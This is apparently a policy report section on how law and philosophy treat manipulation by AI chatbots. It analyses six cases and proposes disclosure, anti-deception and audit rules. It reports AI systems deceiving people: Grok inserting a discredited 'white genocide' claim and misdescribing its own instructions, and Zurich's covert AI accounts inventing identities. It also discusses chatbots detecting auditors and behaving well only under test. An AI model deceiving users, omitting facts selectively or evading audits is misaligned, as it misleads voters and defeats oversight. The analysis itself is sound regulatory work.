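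### Misleading people with true statements

Suppose the port company runs ten ports abroad. After the company took over, dockers' wages rose at three of them and fell at seven. A voter asks the chatbot what happened to wages at the company's other ports, and the chatbot reports only the increases at the three. Every figure is correct, so a fact-checker would give the reply a perfect score, but the voter will probably conclude that the company is good for wages.

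Rand, quoted by AIhub, makes the same point about the voter experiments when he says that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". So the accuracy scores in these studies probably understate how much of the content was misleading.

DeepMind's cards are an example of selection. In the policy studies, the researchers told participants that the cards summarised opinions from top search results, but chose six cards that all supported the same side. Nearly a third of the people who started on the other side switched after reading them. The studies had no group that read nothing, so we can't tell how many would have switched anyway.

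It is less clear whether the legal notion of deception covers the reply about wages. The Australian definition refers to deception by words or other conduct, but does not specify whether true words can deceive. In ordinary English they can, and English criminal law has punished something similar. In 1931 a jury convicted Lord Kylsant, the chairman of a shipping company, over a prospectus that gave true figures for past dividends but concealed that the company had been paying them out of old reserves.

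On that approach, the chatbot's reply is deceptive if the operator told it to leave out the seven ports. The voter asked about the company's ports in general, and naming three without qualification implies that they are typical. If the voter had asked for the best case for the lease, the same reply would not imply that, because people expect an advocate to be selective. A notice that the company pays for the chatbot would also weaken the implication somewhat, but it wouldn't tell the voter about the falling wages. If the model mentioned only three ports because it had information on no others, the voter would be just as misinformed, but nobody would have intended it.

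An auditor could test this by asking the chatbot how many ports saw wages fall. If it answers "seven", the information was at least available to a voter who thought to ask. If it avoids the question, and the same model answers correctly without the operator's instructions, that is good evidence of deliberate selection. But the auditor has to already know about the seven ports, and someone has to decide which omissions matter, because a short answer about a port lease will always leave out most of the facts.

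### A rule about outcomes or a rule about cues

A regulator could limit how much a chatbot changes people's minds, or it could prohibit manipulative cues. The experiments suggest these two rules would cover quite different conversations.

A test based on outcomes would cover honest persuasion, such as the conversations in which DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot corrected misconceptions about economics. It would also miss an invented audit that no one believed. A single limit would be hard to set, since Indian participants in DeepMind's research differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons.

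The main argument for an outcome test is that it doesn't depend on a list of tactics. In the petition experiments, eight quite different strategies all worked, so a company forbidden to use one could switch to another. A regulator might also care about influence on an election however it came about. The EU's ban avoids some of the difficulty by requiring both a manipulative or deceptive technique and significant harm, but that means it isn't really an outcome test.

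Outcomes may be more useful for deciding which systems to examine. According to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind now tracks whether its models could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that lead to severe harm. A company can take precautions with a highly persuasive model without concluding that any particular conversation was wrong.

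A test of cues would cover attempts that fail to influence anyone. That is a drawback if the purpose is to prevent changes in public opinion, but not if manipulation wrongs the person it is aimed at. Someone who tries to frighten a voter with an invented threat has treated the voter badly even if the voter doesn't take it seriously. Developers can also check for cues before release, without recruiting thousands of people for each new model.

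Pointing out signs of manipulation may also help users. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested an interface that identifies manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during a conversation. Among 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, those with the interface moved 78% less towards that aim. The interface disclosed the tactics and incentives together, so we don't know which mattered more. The experiment didn't include an honest chatbot, so it didn't test whether the interface raises false alarms, which might make people reject good advice.

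False alarms are likely because cues are hard to judge. DeepMind's AI judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples, but agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time on harder ones. Experts agreed with the judge more than with laypeople, but even that agreement was weak. Whether an appeal to fear is manipulative also depends on the facts. Telling a docker that the lease will eliminate 400 jobs is a useful warning if true, but a scare tactic if the real number is 20. A regulator who looks for cues therefore still has to check whether the chatbot's claims are true.

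These difficulties are a reason to penalise only clear cases, such as an invented threat or a false deadline, and to use outcomes to choose which chatbots to inspect. A chatbot that persuaded many voters with honest reasons would be inspected but not fined. Inventing an audit would make a chatbot liable even if no voter believed it.

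## The criteria applied to six cases

The criteria of covertness, deception, coercion and agency cover different conduct, so a chatbot can pass one test and fail another. Six cases illustrate these differences. The labelled campaign chatbot is invented, and the other five come from real systems or experiments.

Suppose a candidate who supports leasing the port runs a chatbot on her website. Each conversation opens with a notice that the chatbot is an AI system, that her campaign pays for it and that it aims to win her votes. When a voter asks about wages at the port company's other ports, the chatbot follows the campaign's instructions and mentions the three where wages rose but omits the seven where they fell.

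Misleading people with mostly true statements can work, though less well than lying. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 if it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 if it argued against. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, the increase shrank to 4.6 points, while the reduction was still 11.0. Under that instruction, 5.9% of its claims for the theories were clearly false, down from 22.8%. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so the model was still usually leading people towards a false conclusion.

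### Grok and South Africa

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began raising the widely discredited claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it did so when users asked about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives an example in which Grok answered a baseball podcast's request for statistics and then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers.

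The next day xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions. The change directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic". Someone had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). In February an xAI co-founder had similarly blamed an employee when Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

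Grok gave conflicting explanations. It told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the claim, but in a reply to another user, quoted by SpaceDaily, it attributed its behaviour to instructions from "my creators at xAI". The company's statement confirms that an instruction existed, so the denial was at least misleading. Evidently, a chatbot's account of its own instructions is not reliable evidence of who is behind its answers.

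### Zurich's accounts on ChangeMyView

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to comment on 1,061 posts without telling the forum.

Their write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. Language models drafted 16 replies to each post, another model chose one, and a researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The accounts then posted them, usually after a delay of about 15 minutes. For some posts, a model also inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.

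The researchers discarded posts that users later deleted, leaving 478. Replies that used the inferred traits earned a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for replies that used only the post, 9% for replies from a model trained on successful past comments, and 3% for human comments. Losing more than half the posts makes these rates less certain, and a delta is a public gesture that may not reflect a lasting change of mind. But in four months, no user said they suspected that a machine had written the comments.

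Some comments contained plain lies about who was writing. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum prohibited AI-generated comments. The researchers apologised for breaking that rule, but argued that the subject was important and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible.

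The university's ethics board had advised the researchers to follow the forum's rules, according to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish the results and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

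### A model that repeats its government's line

The facts are less clear for foreign-made models. Hanhijärvi warns that the AI tools used by influence networks promote a distorted worldview because their training data are biased or deficient. China also has a motive to spread its views through technology, since it wants more "discourse power", the ability to shape the international order to suit its interests and values. But this motive doesn't show that the state directed any particular answer a model gives.

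Hanhijärvi's definition of information manipulation has three parts: a coordinated campaign, false or consciously distorted information, and a political intention to cause harm. Suppose a student abroad asks a Chinese-made model about Xinjiang and gets the Communist Party's version. The information may be distorted, but there may be no campaign aimed at the student and no intention to harm anyone. If officials had ordered the developer to spread the party's version abroad, the same answer could be part of such a campaign. The student can't tell from the answer whether officials gave that order.

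### Talking people out of conspiracy beliefs

The evidence for chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories is much stronger. An experiment published in *Science* in 2024 and cited in the *International AI Safety Report* found a lasting drop in such beliefs. The journal later published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which describes errors in the public dataset and inconsistencies in how the researchers had screened participants. The researchers reported that a corrected analysis gave results of about the same size, which *Science* was still evaluating when the notice appeared.

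Other experiments support the finding. Political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced it in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. In Hopkins, Costello and colleagues' *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), AI conversations also reduced confidence in election-fraud claims among 1,802 Republicans who had endorsed them.

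Chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories even before the facts are clear. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. The 472 participants in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second already held conspiratorial views about these events. On a 100-point scale, talking to a chatbot about the event lowered their belief by about 7 points more than talking to one about an irrelevant topic, and by about 6 points more than reading a list of the known facts.

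Very little was known about the man who shot at Trump. In conversations about that shooting, the chatbot relied less on evidence than it did with older theories, and more on urging caution, asking open questions and recommending credible sources. Two months after the Trump conversations, participants were less inclined to think the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. The Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later attack on a Michigan church, though participants scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

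These conversations involved more than facts. In the Kirk experiment, the chatbot often pointed out the harm that conspiracy theories do, and one example from the research is disrespect to victims and their families. That could be a fair moral reason or a mild appeal to guilt, depending on how the chatbot uses it.

### The same questions for each case

In the first table, the entries for the Zurich accounts cover all their comments. Those for the companion app apply if it answers a goodbye with a guilt-inducing message, and those for the foreign-made model apply if its answers are distorted.

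| Question | Campaign chatbot | Grok | Zurich accounts | Companion app | Foreign-made model | Conspiracy debunker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the machine hidden? | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Is the sponsor hidden? | No | Partly: the operator is known, but not who changed the instructions | Yes | No | Perhaps, if a state is involved | Not if it names its operator |
| Is the aim hidden? | No | Yes | Partly: the forum expects persuasion, but not an experiment | Mostly not | Yes, if there is one | Not if it announces its purpose |
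| Is the method hidden? | Yes, the omission | Mostly not | Yes, including the profiling | Mostly not | Yes | Mostly not |
| Is anything false or misleading? | Yes | Yes | Yes, the invented identities | Sometimes | Yes | Occasionally |
| Is there pressure or inducement? | No | No | Not as a rule | Pressure | No | Little |
| Is there a principal? | The campaign | Disputed: xAI disowned the change | The researchers | The operator | The developer, perhaps a state | Whoever runs it |
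| Is there an intention to influence? | Yes | Yes, by whoever changed the instructions | Yes | The operator may be only reckless | Unclear | Yes |

The second table applies the main philosophical theories of manipulation. For the Zurich accounts, it covers only comments that made a sound argument without inventing an identity, because the others are easy to condemn.

| Is it manipulation if manipulation is… | Campaign chatbot | Grok | Zurich accounts | Companion app | Foreign-made model | Conspiracy debunker |
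|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden influence? | Yes | Probably | Yes | No | Only if someone meant to hide the slant | No |
| getting round reason? | Yes | Doubtful | No | If guilt stops the user from judging properly | If the answers undermine the user's judgement | No |
| causing a faulty state of mind? | Yes | Probably | Not about the topic | If the guilt is unwarranted | Yes, by an objective standard | No |
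| pressure? | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| carelessness about reasons? | Probably | Probably | Depends on how the system chose its replies | Yes | Depends on the training | Not if it keeps to good evidence |

The campaign chatbot is the clearest case of manipulation, even though it discloses everything that existing laws would normally require. The debunker is designed to change people's minds, but its persuasion is the most clearly acceptable of the six cases.

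### Where the law and philosophy part

The companion app acts openly yet seems manipulative. Turnbull's formula barely covers it, but every philosophical account except hidden influence can provide grounds for condemning it. A rule for AI therefore needs to ban this kind of pressure even when it is open.

The Zurich comments that contained only sound arguments are the reverse case. They were covert, but a reader who changed their mind had good reasons for doing so. The researchers said in their defense that none of their comments advocated harmful positions. This bears on outcome harm but does not answer the complaint about process. Members had joined a forum that banned AI-generated comments, so they were entitled to assume they were debating people.

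Kant's point about publicity applies here, since the researchers said that the plan could not survive disclosure. Disclosure would have ended the study mainly because the moderators would have removed the accounts. The arguments would probably still have worked, because Boissin and colleagues' chatbot persuaded people about equally well whether or not they thought it was human. The secrecy kept the members from deciding whom to admit to their discussion, which can be wrong even if nobody's reasoning suffered.

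It seems unnecessary to settle whether that was manipulation. All the comments would breach a duty to disclose that an AI wrote them, and those in which the AI invented a rape victim would also breach a ban on deception, which is more serious.

### A candidate rule

This report proposes the following new rule. It takes the link to a principal from foreign-influence law and the concerns about trickery and pressure from philosophers, and adds a way to check what chatbots do.

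1. Anyone who directs an AI system to win people over to one side of a political question must tell those people that it is a machine, who is behind it and what it aims to persuade them of. They must do so before it starts arguing, and enter the same information in a public register.
2. Whatever they have disclosed, developers and operators may not intentionally or recklessly use or release a system that deceives people or puts exploitative pressure on them.
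3. Independent auditors regularly ask widely used systems the same questions, compare the answers and publish the results. If they find a suspicious difference, a regulator may inspect the system's instructions and the record of changes to them.

"Directs" includes training, payment and written instructions, but not a request by the user who receives the answer. Deception includes selecting true statements to create a false impression. Pressure is exploitative if it uses fear, guilt, loneliness or attachment without giving the person a good reason to comply, or if it continues after the person clearly refuses. A true and relevant warning about job losses is allowed. The penalties would be corrections and fines, not prison.

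Under this rule, the campaign chatbot satisfies the disclosure duty but violates the ban on deception. The companion app violates the ban on pressure if its operator knew of the risk and released the app anyway. The debunker complies if it announces its purpose and uses only honest arguments.

Whoever changed Grok's instructions violated the disclosure duty. xAI would also be responsible if it had been reckless about who could make such changes. The February incident would strengthen the case for recklessness because it had already exposed the danger.

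Developers can do something about operators who give improper instructions. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied with the same instructions. A developer that knows its model will invent evidence on request could reasonably be required to fix this or limit who can use the model.

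### Comparing answers to the same questions

Audits are necessary because users are poor at noticing deception, and a regulator that relied on complaints might receive more about honest chatbots than about deceptive ones. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues removed GPT-4o's safeguards, participants rated its arguments for conspiracy theories as slightly stronger than its arguments against them. They also found it more collaborative when it was misleading them.

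An auditor keeps the question the same and changes one other thing.

| What changes | What a difference could reveal |
|---|---|
| The date | A new instruction, as with Grok |
| Whether the operator's instructions are active | The operator's slant |
| The user's stated politics or location | Different treatment of different voters |
| The country whose government the question concerns | A line that favours one state |

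Researchers already do something similar. Kate FitzGerald, of Queensland University of Technology's Digital Media Research Centre, describes an audit in which researchers asked several chatbots, including Grok in two modes, about nine conspiracy theories. They worded the questions as a "casually curious" person might, so the answers are a better guide to everyday use than an expert's attempt to trick the system would be.

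Chatbots' answers vary between conversations, so one odd reply is weak evidence. Suppose a chatbot favours the port lease in 50 of 100 conversations without the operator's instructions and in 70 of 100 with them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 100 such comparisons. With only ten conversations of each kind, chance could easily explain a difference of five against seven.

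Rare insertions take longer to detect. Velez and colleagues' stealthy assistant raised its subject in about 3.4% of conversations. An auditor sampling similar conversations at random would need about 87 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one insertion. Asking about the subject directly would be quicker, but auditors don't always know which subject to ask about.

A comparison also can't show which answer is right or who caused the change. A chatbot may become more critical of the port company because a real scandal has broken, so an unexplained difference should lead to an inspection before any fine.

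After the South Africa incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so that people could comment on every change. Publishing them makes an auditor's work easier, but a reader can't tell whether the published instructions are the ones in use, and the instructions don't reveal a slant that comes from training.

### How operators could evade the rule

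The simplest way to evade the rule is to give a vague notice, such as "some answers may reflect partner content". The rule prevents this by requiring the sponsor's name and the position it wants people to adopt. A port company could also pay through a front group called Citizens for Growth, so the register would have to name whoever ultimately provides the money. Tracing that money is an old problem in election law, and it is no easier with chatbots.

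A system could behave well only when it detects an auditor, as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner during emissions tests. Auditors can make themselves harder to detect by using ordinary accounts and varying their wording. They could also ask volunteers to submit their own conversations. None of these precautions is certain to work.

The rule is much better suited to large companies' chatbots than to secret networks, because the people who ignore it altogether are the hardest to catch. An auditor can test Grok because it is publicly available, but would not have known which ChangeMyView accounts to test. A foreign bot farm could run a downloaded model out of the regulator's reach. Social media companies would have to find the accounts themselves, and the law would mostly help by giving them a clear reason to remove the ones they found.

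Campaigns could also plant articles online for chatbots to repeat. The chatbot's operator has not directed the persuasion and may not know about it, so the disclosure duty would not apply to the answer. Comparing answers over time might reveal a change in what the chatbot says, but the practical remedy is for chatbots to show their sources.

### The cost to ordinary speech

A citizen who asks an AI system to draft a letter against the lease and sends it under her own name does not need to register, because she is the speaker and the system never talks to her readers. She would need to disclose a bot that argued with thousands of voters on her behalf. She would be exempt if the bot contacted only a few people, though any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary.

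Disclosure could also weaken honest persuasion, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about political bias did. A health agency's chatbot might correct fewer false beliefs if its notice made people suspicious. I would accept this drawback for political persuasion because voters have a legitimate interest in knowing who wants their support.

The ban on deception is more dangerous because officials could use it against claims they dislike. Within a week of the first attempt on Trump's life, half of Americans had heard claims that it was staged, according to a survey cited by Costello, Rabb and colleagues. A regulator that punished every unsupported claim that week would have been enforcing an official account before one properly existed. A chatbot would have been just as wrong to assure people that investigators had ruled out every accomplice.

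The regulator should therefore have to prove in court that the operator knew a claim was false or misleading when the chatbot made it, or knew of a substantial risk that it was. An opinion, an honest mistake or an unpopular reading of incomplete evidence would not be enough. This would let some falsehoods through, especially during a crisis, when they may do the most damage. Otherwise, officials would decide what people may hear about events that those officials may have mishandled.

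### Systems that nobody instructed

If a foreign-made model repeats its government's line only because of its training data, nobody has directed it to persuade anyone, so the disclosure duty does not apply. The developer has not intentionally deceived anyone either. An audit can change this by making the developer aware that the model repeats the government's line.

Suppose auditors ask a model about a well-documented massacre, and its answers deny the killings in 80 of 100 conversations. The regulator sends the results to the developer. If the developer corrects the model, the matter ends. If the developer keeps offering it unchanged, the ban on reckless deception applies, because the developer now knows that the model misleads people. The original developer may no longer control copies of a model that anyone can download, so the regulator would have to notify the companies that use those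 copies in their products.

If the developer replies that its own country's law forbids an accurate answer, that law is a form of direction, and the developer should disclose it to users who ask about the subject. The same duty would apply to a democracy's restrictions. A chatbot in Brazil could tell users that the law forbids it to recommend candidates, which is more informative than an unexplained refusal.

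A milder slant would remain lawful. A model might describe foreign investment slightly too favorably in every answer without saying anything false or pressuring anyone. Auditors could publish a measure of the slant, and users could choose another chatbot, but to impose a fine, officials would have to decide how favorably a neutral chatbot should describe foreign investment.
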